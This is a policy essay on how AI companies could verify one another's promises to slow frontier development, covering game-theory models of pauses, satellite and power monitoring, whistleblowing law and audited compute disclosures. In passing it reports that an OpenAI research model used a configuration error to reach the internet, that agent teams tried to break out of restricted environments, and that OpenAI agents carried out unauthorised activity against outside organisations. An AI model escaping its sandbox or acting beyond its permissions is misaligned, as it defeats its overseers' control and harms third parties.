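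Suppose, for example, that developing at full speed raises a company's own profits by 12 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 4 per cent, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If both companies race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by 4 percentage points a year, which is half the difference between 12 and 4. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, pacing breaks down if this risk is below 4 per cent a year. Above 6 per cent, which is half of 12, a permanent race is unstable because a company gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Between 4 and 6 per cent, both pacing and racing are stable, and each company does what it expects the other to do.

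Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company's new models stay hidden from the other for a fixed time before release. A longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. At low risk, pacing fails however short the delay is, and at high risk it survives any delay. Transparency about internal models affects whether pacing survives only at intermediate risk, where the delay must be short enough. Better monitoring therefore can't sustain an agreement between companies that consider the danger small.

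*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a gloomier result for companies that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. With imperfect monitoring, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will give up first.

### Why an honest party may refuse inspectors

In these models, better monitoring never does harm. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it often does harm, and that this is the main reason states sign so few arms control agreements. Rivals could save money by agreeing to arm less, and the common explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. But a state can prove that it is complying by giving inspectors enough access, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't do that.

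Coe and Vaynman argue that an arms-control deal has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep to the deal (the security requirement). For example, an inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to destroy the base.

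Suppose deterrence requires a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating. If the inspected state can safely allow enough access for a 75 per cent chance, any access that gives a chance between 60 and 75 per cent will work. If it can safely allow only enough for a 40 per cent chance, no deal is possible, although both states would be better off with one and perhaps neither intends to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat.

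Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the building of large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement, but they are weaker evidence that it was usually the main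 obstacle, because the governments had other reasons to distrust each other.

For AI companies, the equivalent danger is losing trade secrets. An evaluator who checks the size of a training run may also learn how the company trains its models. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when other secrets are "colocated" with the thing being limited, and milder at sites that civilian firms run. Being civilian firms does little to ease the trade-off for AI companies, because the code and logs that could prove compliance are often trade secrets themselves.

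In other ways, the argument is weaker for companies than for states. A state that exposes its defences may be invaded, whereas a company that leaks a training method loses revenue or part of its lead, which money can partly make up for. A company can also admit an independent evaluator who tells its rivals only whether it complied. In the model, the monitoring state learns the secrets itself. Independence doesn't remove the fear completely, since the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations and Iraq still expected Washington to benefit. The trade-off prevents agreements between states because one side may break the deal to exploit what it has learned. A company that picks up a rival's training trick can profit from it while keeping the deal, so leaks make an agreement less attractive but don't necessarily destroy it.

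In the main version of the model, one state might arm and another monitors it, which doesn't describe AI companies well. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of employing inspectors as negligible and concentrate on the danger of revealing secrets. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead assumes that monitoring is expensive and leaves out that danger. Gan's model concerns two countries rather than two companies.

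One country leads, and the other is six months behind. They agree to pause work on more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower might secretly resume the paused work. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts too, and both are back in an open race.

Gan's response window starts when the cheating starts, so it has to cover detection as well as the response. In the earlier example of a forbidden 90-day training run, the window would be the full 90 days, not the 50 that remained after detection. The leader's window is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level, minus the time the leader needs to restart. At the beginning of the pause, the follower is only six months behind but needs 12 months to reach that level, because it starts out making 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries and has less to absorb as it gets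 closer.

The window then shrinks, because a pause stops research but doesn't stop anyone from installing chips. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a secret programme that begins in month 24 has 16 times as much compute as one that begins on the first day. It catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

Gan combines this with an inspection game in which each country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. G is therefore 0.7, L is 1.5, and the detection threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. If monitoring would uncover a violation at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of uncovering it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so a shorter window requires a higher m to reach the threshold. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Because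 cooperating is worth only 1.5 more than racing, a country will not accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the chance of detection reaches 32 per cent only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would rather race than accept the monitoring required.

Gan's figures show the squeeze:

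| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detection rate needed (per month) | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs (racing = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

When cooperation ends depends on the cost of monitoring and how long the leader needs to restart. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation ends in month 10.9.

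The countries can also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and verify that promise together with the pause. In Gan's example, this reduces the risk of catastrophe when both countries cooperate from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation becomes more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5.

In this model, a 32 per cent chance of detection deters cheating by making it unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, far more than either country would pay for.

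The dates deserve little weight because they are sensitive to the values assigned to the countries. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values that the countries place on survival and control, and describes the other national values as illustrative too. The results also depend on the chance of catastrophe in an open race, which is 40 per cent in the game but 80 per cent in the paper's simulation of AI development. With the simulation's risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused and lose its lead than restart such a dangerous race, so the follower would not be punished if caught cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and an agreement becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Similarly, if an AI company says publicly that racing could be catastrophic, its rivals may doubt that it would resume racing to punish them.

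How long cooperation lasts depends on how fast compute grows. Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes the six-month doubling from the trend since the early 2010s in the compute used to train machine-learning models. In the model, the doubling applies to all the chips a country owns, which isn't quite the same thing. A pause might also discourage investment in chips, which would make cooperation last longer. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end in month 10.9.

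Being overtaken during a pause may also not be decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. How soon the follower overtakes therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. It might well be, since a company could use a secretly trained model for its own research long before it could sell it.

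### Rivals that are nearly level

The leading AI companies are much closer together than the two countries in the main example. Gan also considers a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost of monitoring, that is too expensive for any agreement to start. At half that cost, an agreement can start, but by Gan's formulas it would last only about five months.

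If the rivals have equally capable AI, a cheater is ahead as soon as it starts cheating, so whether an agreement can hold depends on how big a lead would be decisive. With the original monitoring cost, an agreement lasts until month 12.4 if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but no agreement is possible if six months is enough. Amodei, as noted earlier, called a delay of six weeks "very substantial".

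Such a short window would require much faster detection, as the earlier example with a 60 per cent threshold shows. If the window is 12 months, a continuing violation has to be found within about 13 months on average, which is longer than the window but still gives a 60 per cent chance of finding it in time. If the window is six weeks, the average has to be about seven weeks. An evaluator who works inside the company every day might find violations that quickly, but occasional visits would not.

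Short leads may be less valuable than Amodei's remark suggests. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three American companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. When all three are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize. A company with a year's lead has a 55 per cent chance, but by the same formula a six-week lead raises its chance only to about 36 per cent. A brief violation would then gain a company little, and a moderate chance of detection might deter it. However, Gan assumed that racing companies devote half their compute to research on more capable AI and chose the value of a lead that would make them do so, rather than estimating that value from market data.

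The same paper explains why the companies race even though all of them would be safer if they slowed down. Each company gets the full commercial benefit of its own speed, but it counts only its share of the extra danger. Gan measures the result by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the total risk before a company accepts it. For N racing companies, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 per cent. A single rule that bound all three would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent.

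This makes parallel pledges look weak. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals cut the share of compute they use for capabilities research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas it would fall to 6 per cent if all three did the same. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to that pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. Detection would have to be backed by a response that penalises the cheater.

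That response is also harder to organise among more than two companies. In a game between two countries, only the victim of a violation can punish it. Among five companies, each may prefer to let the others resume racing and take the risk. A company that never joined the agreement can keep advancing while the members argue.

Gan's clock applies most directly to two of the test provisions, a pause in training and a ceiling on the largest run, because a company that keeps buying chips can carry out a forbidden run faster each month. It applies much less to safety testing before release, since extra chips don't make a skipped test easier to hide.

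## What one company can see of another without its consent

Companies that are only weeks apart need to spot each other's violations within weeks. Watching from outside is attractive because it doesn't need the rival's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways for governments to check an agreement on AI. Five, which Wasil and colleagues call national technical means, don't need the suspected country's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five need access or special hardware. They are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, tracking of chips' locations, and chips that automatically report forbidden uses.

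The list covers methods for detecting unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. Wasil and colleagues think the first five can find large facilities and unusual flows of power, chips and money, but consider them weak against violations that happen in software and against determined concealment. A company is further limited because it can't lawfully tap cables, recruit spies or order a bank to open its records.

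### Satellites, permits and drones

Anyone can buy satellite pictures sharp enough to count the fans on a roof. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, uses them to estimate the size of the world's largest AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find a site through news reports, permits or a search of satellite images, and recognise a data centre by its outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. The chips turn electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling fans indicate how much power the chips can use. Dividing that power by the consumption of a typical chip and its server gives an estimate of the number of chips.

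The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. But when Epoch mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch thinks 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

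Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026, updated 6 November) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. The true figure is probably between 740 and 1,450 megawatts, given Epoch's margin of error. xAI's Colossus 2 is second at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at about 824, close to the 800 or so that the city of San Diego uses on average.

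A company could lawfully track a competitor's data centers or pay somebody else to do it. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes a commercial product from the research firm SemiAnalysis that tracks 5,000 facilities through property records, permits and power use. Satellite images are a useful check on paperwork, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications.

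Wasil and colleagues suggest that a cheater could hide a data centre by building it underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water. A private company would find that difficult at the scale of New Carlisle, because it would need permits, builders and lenders. Smaller sites are a bigger gap in what outsiders can see. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The database leaves out most facilities that opened before 2024 and may miss sites below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

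### Power, chips and money

Epoch's figures show how much power a site can draw, but its actual consumption would tell an observer more. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have used electricity data to question China's reported growth, and that energy use could similarly give a rough estimate of the computing done at a site. They expect a government to get the readings by espionage or by installing meters on the grid, neither of which a company can do. Grid data would also miss any power that a site generates with its own gas turbines. A company could fly a drone with a thermal camera where aviation and privacy law allow, as Epoch sometimes does to tell whether a site is operating, but it would observe the site only occasionally.

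Customs records could reveal a surge in chip imports that a region's known data centres don't account for. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent Blue Lantern, a US government programme that checks who ends up with exported defence equipment. A company has no right to customs records, though it can buy commercial shipping data and read suppliers' accounts. Even complete records would be less useful to American companies checking on each other than to countries doing the same, because the listed importer of a chip may be a server maker that later supplies it to an AI company.

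Banks report suspicious transactions to governments, so a company tracking a rival's spending has to rely on published accounts, loan documents and announcements of large purchases. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. If a rival's accounts showed $2.6 billion of servers and networking equipment that no known site could hold, the rival might have an undiscovered 100-megawatt data centre. But a rival that rents its chips reports rental costs instead, which may not identify any building.

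### Why a busy building proves little

Even a rival that could measure a site's power use perfectly would not know what the chips were doing. Epoch AI's *Data centers* notes that a company may use the same facility to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers. It can do all three at once on different chips.

People ask fewer questions at night, but this may not help an observer recognise customer traffic. A company with expensive chips will want to fill the quiet hours with other work, so its total computing load may hardly change. Reinforcement learning is even harder to distinguish from customer traffic, because so much of it is inference. Telling these jobs apart reliably would take evidence from the chips themselves.

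Renting also makes it uncertain whose work an observer is seeing. AI companies rent from cloud providers such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch says the arrangement for any given data centre is often secret. A building that draws 500 megawatts might serve one AI company, or three AI companies and a thousand other customers. A company could also carry out a forbidden run in a building that nobody associates with it. The cloud provider knows how many chips each customer rents, but it normally has to keep its customers' business confidential. Some providers, such as Google, also develop competing models.

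### OpenAI's pause, seen from outside

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a good test because competitors might have wanted to match it. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, testing and inference in which its most capable models used tools, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account.

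A rival watching Abilene would have seen the same buildings with the same capacity before, during and after the pause. A thermal camera might have detected a drop in heat if many chips had been idle, but OpenAI had good reason to use them for other jobs. Suppose the paused jobs had used 30 per cent of a site and OpenAI had filled half the gap with customer requests. The remaining 15 per cent drop could just as easily have come from maintenance or low demand over a weekend.

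OpenAI's earlier pause, in the summer, would have been even harder to see. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that the pause did not cover all research, training or customer-facing products. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones remained on hold.

Released products would not have helped over so short a time, because a new model shows what its developer can do but not in which weeks it was trained.

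The end of the September pause matters most for a pacing agreement. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had not promised competitors any notice, so it broke no commitment. But a company that had paused its own training to match, and waited for the announcement before restarting, would have paused for 22 days longer than OpenAI, which is twice the length of OpenAI's pause.

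### What insiders could report

OpenAI's own staff knew when training resumed. Insiders can report what satellites can't detect, such as the purpose of a workload or the day a new model started internal work, so whistleblowers could in principle expose a breach of any of the six test provisions. But somebody has to know about the breach, recognise it and be willing to take the risk of reporting it, so a rival learns very little if nobody comes forward.

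Governments can make whistleblowing more attractive despite its risks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and Wasil and colleagues cite a case against Merrill Lynch in which three people received $83 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests anonymous reporting and efforts to make whistleblowing more acceptable. It treats spying as a separate activity for national intelligence agencies, which have decades of experience.

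A company might restrict information to a small team or stop staff from contacting the verifier. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews with employees, but those need the company's consent. The number of potential witnesses may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the work.

### Where watching becomes unlawful

A company that copied the government's reward scheme by paying a rival's engineer for evidence of a breach would probably break the law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits acquiring a trade secret by improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and persuading somebody to break a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering, which means working out a secret from a lawfully obtained product, is not improper under the Act, although the product's terms of use may forbid it.

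In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970), a US appeals court applying Texas law held that photographing an unfinished DuPont chemical plant from an aircraft was an improper way to obtain a secret process. The plant had no roof yet, so the pictures could reveal the process. Pictures of cooling fans reveal much less, and anyone can buy them, so Epoch's kind of research is probably safe. Using a drone to photograph a rival's network layout through an open wall would be much riskier.

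Bugging a room is a crime regardless of the purpose. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in an executive conference room. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that the complaint gave no details of how he might have wanted to use the recordings. Cases like this give companies a legitimate reason to investigate their staff's outside contacts, which can make honest whistleblowers nervous.

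Existing whistleblower laws would not protect every employee who reports that their company broke an agreement with its rivals. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The European Union's AI Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report violations of that Act. But a company that secretly exceeds a training limit it agreed to with its rivals may have broken only a contract. If an employee told a rival directly, both the employee and the rival could be sued.

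### A non-interference clause for companies

The ABM Treaty protected outside observation by banning interference and deliberate concealment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows the same language so that the United States and China can watch each other with their intelligence services. A version for companies would have to rely on lawful observation and on staff. It might read:

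1. Each company may check the others' compliance through satellite images, public records, tests of released products and other lawful means.
2. No company will obstruct these checks, for example by buying exclusive rights to images of its sites.
3. No company will deliberately conceal work that the agreement covers, for example by moving it to a secret subsidiary.
4. No company will punish anyone who in good faith reports a suspected breach to an agreed independent recipient, and no confidentiality agreement will prevent such a report.

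The ban on obstruction would be easy to keep but would achieve little, because the satellites and public records belong to other people. The ban on concealment has a more serious problem. The ABM Treaty exempted current construction practices, and a similar exemption here would cover most of what an observer wants to know, since companies already keep their rental contracts and training schedules secret for ordinary commercial reasons. Without the exemption, somebody would have to prove that a company kept a contract secret in order to cheat. Requiring each company to list all the sites it uses would be simpler, but the company would then be declaring its activities, not just tolerating observation.

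Recent events at OpenAI test the ban on retaliation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the departures of three employees on 1 October. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives both sides. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety and had pressed for more cooperation across the industry. OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, examined their phones, and fired them about a week later. It said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and the outside researcher denies being the source of a leak to the press.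 Korbak said colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties.

The draft clause probably would not have protected them, because they had argued for an agreement, not reported a breach of one, and OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing them. An outsider can't tell whose account is right, and a real dispute under the clause might look much the same. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with the outside researcher, yet his private messages to that person became grounds for suspicion.

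A better clause would specify in advance who receives reports and through which channel, so that reporting this way could never count as a leak. It would also require written reasons for dismissing anyone who had made a report, which the three researchers say they never received, and let an independent arbitrator examine the evidence. The arbitrator would have to protect the company too, because an employee who expected to be fired for leaking could file a report just to gain protection. Companies would have to waive some of their secrecy rights beforehand, so even whistleblowing works properly only with the rival's consent.

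### Which promises outsiders could check

Outside observation is most useful for checking a ceiling on the largest training run, because it can show that a site is too small to complete a given run quickly. Take a 1,000-megawatt site whose chips draw 1,000 watts each and perform 10^15 operations a second. By Epoch's rule of thumb, the other hardware adds 74 per cent to the power, so the site holds about 575,000 chips. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, these would complete a run of 10^26 operations in five days, while a 20-megawatt site would need more than eight months. If the ceiling were 10^26, a rival could therefore rule out a violation at the small site for several months, but not at the large one. A run of 10^28 operations would take even the large site well over a year. Faster chips would shorten these times, and a company could split one run between several sites.

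If a company agrees to limit the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research, outsiders can estimate part of its total compute but not how much goes to that research. They can't see when the company starts using a new model internally, or whether it has paused one kind of training while other work continues. They can look for obvious faults in a released product, but they can't confirm that the company ran the safety tests it promised.

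Even an incident with outside victims can stay hidden. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and many of those organisations may not have noticed it themselves. A competitor has no subpoena power, and even a government that has it can struggle to learn more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general calls one of at least 80 cyber incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively, and no court has tested the allegations.

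The six provisions don't include a limit on new data-centre capacity, the promise that outsiders could check best. Large sites take months or years to build, and satellite images show the cleared land and the roofs long before the chips start running. In Gan's model, growth in compute makes a pause harder to police, and such a limit would also slow that growth. But it would restrict serving customers as much as training.

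## What companies declare, and how declarations can be checked

A company that wants to know whether a rival is keeping its promises has to rely mostly on what the rival tells it. Governments had the same problem, and START I and New START reduced it by specifying in advance what each declaration had to contain and letting inspectors check some of what was declared. AI companies publish a lot about themselves, but mainly to inform customers and regulators about dangers. Little of it would help a competitor tell whether the company had slowed down.

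### What the published documents contain

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. Some companies also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers from all their models, including those that only their own staff use. Anthropic published a redacted risk report in August 2026, and Amodei links to it in his first essay on pacing.

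SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires the third kind of document. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports certain "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. The internal-use summaries and incident reports go to the state, so competitors don't see them.

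Measured against the six test provisions, these documents leave large gaps:

| Provision | What the documents disclose | What they omit |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the largest training run | That a company covered by SB 53 has trained or begun a model above 10^26 operations | How large its biggest run was |
| Ceiling on the share of compute for capabilities research | Almost nothing | Total compute, and how the company divides it |
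| Delay before internal use | How the company assesses the risks of internal use | A dated record of when training ended and internal work began |
| Safety testing before release | Many tests and results, and the role of outside evaluators | Proof that the testers had the same model as the customers |
| Pause in a named kind of training | Whatever the company chooses to announce | A list of workloads that would show the absence of that training |
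| Prompt reporting of incidents | Selected incidents, with some others reported to California | Incidents outside the legal definition, and those the company missed |

Companies' current declarations cover safety testing best, because system cards are meant to report it. They cover a limit on the largest training run poorly, because a rival needs to know that a run stayed below a threshold, and disclosures under SB 53 show only that a company has exceeded one or set out to do so.

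Companies used to publish more about how they trained their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights (175 billion), the amount of training text (300 billion tokens) and the number of operations used in training (3.14 × 10^23). Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per weight per token, which comes to 3.15 × 10^23, so any reader could check the three figures against one another. When OpenAI described GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition as one reason.

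thezvi finds that risk reports often reveal things that embarrass the companies, which is some evidence of candour. But he doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He also points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy. A competitor would need to know which of the two Anthropic would treat as binding in a dispute.

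SB 53's penalties also look small. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). By the deterrence formula, a fine of that size would barely deter a company unless detection were nearly certain, although damage to the company's reputation could cost it much more.

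### Anthropic's postponed training run

Competitors must take much of Anthropic's delay to its next model on trust. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027 and may postpone it again if its safeguards are not ready. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when the run begins.

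The same post also gives the best reason to believe the announcement. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue a company over a false statement in its prospectus, so the critic accepts that Anthropic did delay something. But "more than a month" is too vague to hold anyone to, and the people who could sue over it are shareholders, who, unlike a competitor, might be pleased to learn that training had secretly gone ahead.

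Anthropic has also continued smaller research during the delay. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if a company postpones a training run but keeps improving its methods, unused improvements accumulate, and progress may come in a burst once the run begins. A rival that matched the delay would therefore want to know how much research Anthropic was still doing, and it can't learn this from the announced dates.

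Anthropic let one outside group, METR, assess its rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions but accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. Anthropic had removed details of what was driving the acceleration because they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Those reasons are plausible, and they would apply to much of the evidence in any pacing agreement.

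Thezvi's *AI #196* recounts that in November OpenAI published a less revealing figure, the improvement in its pretrained models' perplexity over time. OpenAI asked other companies to do the same and proposed the measure as a tool for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A company could promise to limit how fast its score improves, and a rival would not need to know how the company trained its models. But two companies' scores are comparable only if they use the same test text and count it the same way. Perplexity also captures little of the effect of reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

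### Logging and classifying every workload

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed on 17 November a declaration designed for checking a slowdown. A company would regularly publish how it divides its compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. This process, which they call a verified compute allocation disclosure, has four steps.

First, the company logs every workload in a database. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and the GPU-hours used, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. For research jobs, the entry also names the owner and links to the code, the data, the AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents that the job started. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens and the account that made the request. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to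 keep the customer's data.

Next, the company adds up the hours and classifies the work. Chips differ in speed, so it converts them into a common unit, such as equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The conversion rate can change each category's share of compute. Suppose a company uses 100,000 new chips for capabilities research and 100,000 old ones for everything else. If a new chip counts as two old ones, capabilities research takes 67 per cent of the compute. If it counts as three, the share is 75 per cent. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion rates.

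People and AI systems then decide together which workloads count as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers training more capable models, experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data, and running internal inference to support any of these. The company estimates its idle compute separately, because some chips are always broken, in reserve or not yet installed.

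Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capabilities research makes it harder to pass off such research as safety work, but it could also discourage some useful safety research. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in counting compute create loopholes, and they also want accounting standards not to discourage responsible work on risks. A method that makes a model both more obedient and more useful would count against a company's capabilities allowance. The company might then prefer safety research with no commercial value, or do less of the research that helps with both. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can get large capabilities gains from work that falls outside the definition.

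The third step is to publish a report, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would give the split, explain the method, estimate the error, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen want the report to appear where lying has consequences. They would start with the framework that SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect that a chief executive and board would then check their own company more carefully to avoid signing a false statement by accident.

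In the last step, an outside auditor verifies the report. The White House Accord's signatories also agreed to hire auditors, but to monitor model safety instead, according to the White House statement that Reuters reported. Publishing these figures rather than swapping them privately might also ease the antitrust problem, but might not remove it.

### What the percentages would mean

Dean and Larsen illustrate a disclosure with example figures for one imaginary company, before and after it slows down. The figures are not estimates for a real company.

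| Use of compute | Without pacing (%) | With pacing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 | 19 |
| Customer traffic that feeds training | 2 | 1 |
| **Total for capabilities** | **66** | **20** |
| Other customer traffic | 19 | 51 |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, such as safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The company keeps all its chips and sells more computing time on them, which should make the proposal easier to accept than a shutdown. In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use the year to set up a more durable policy. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

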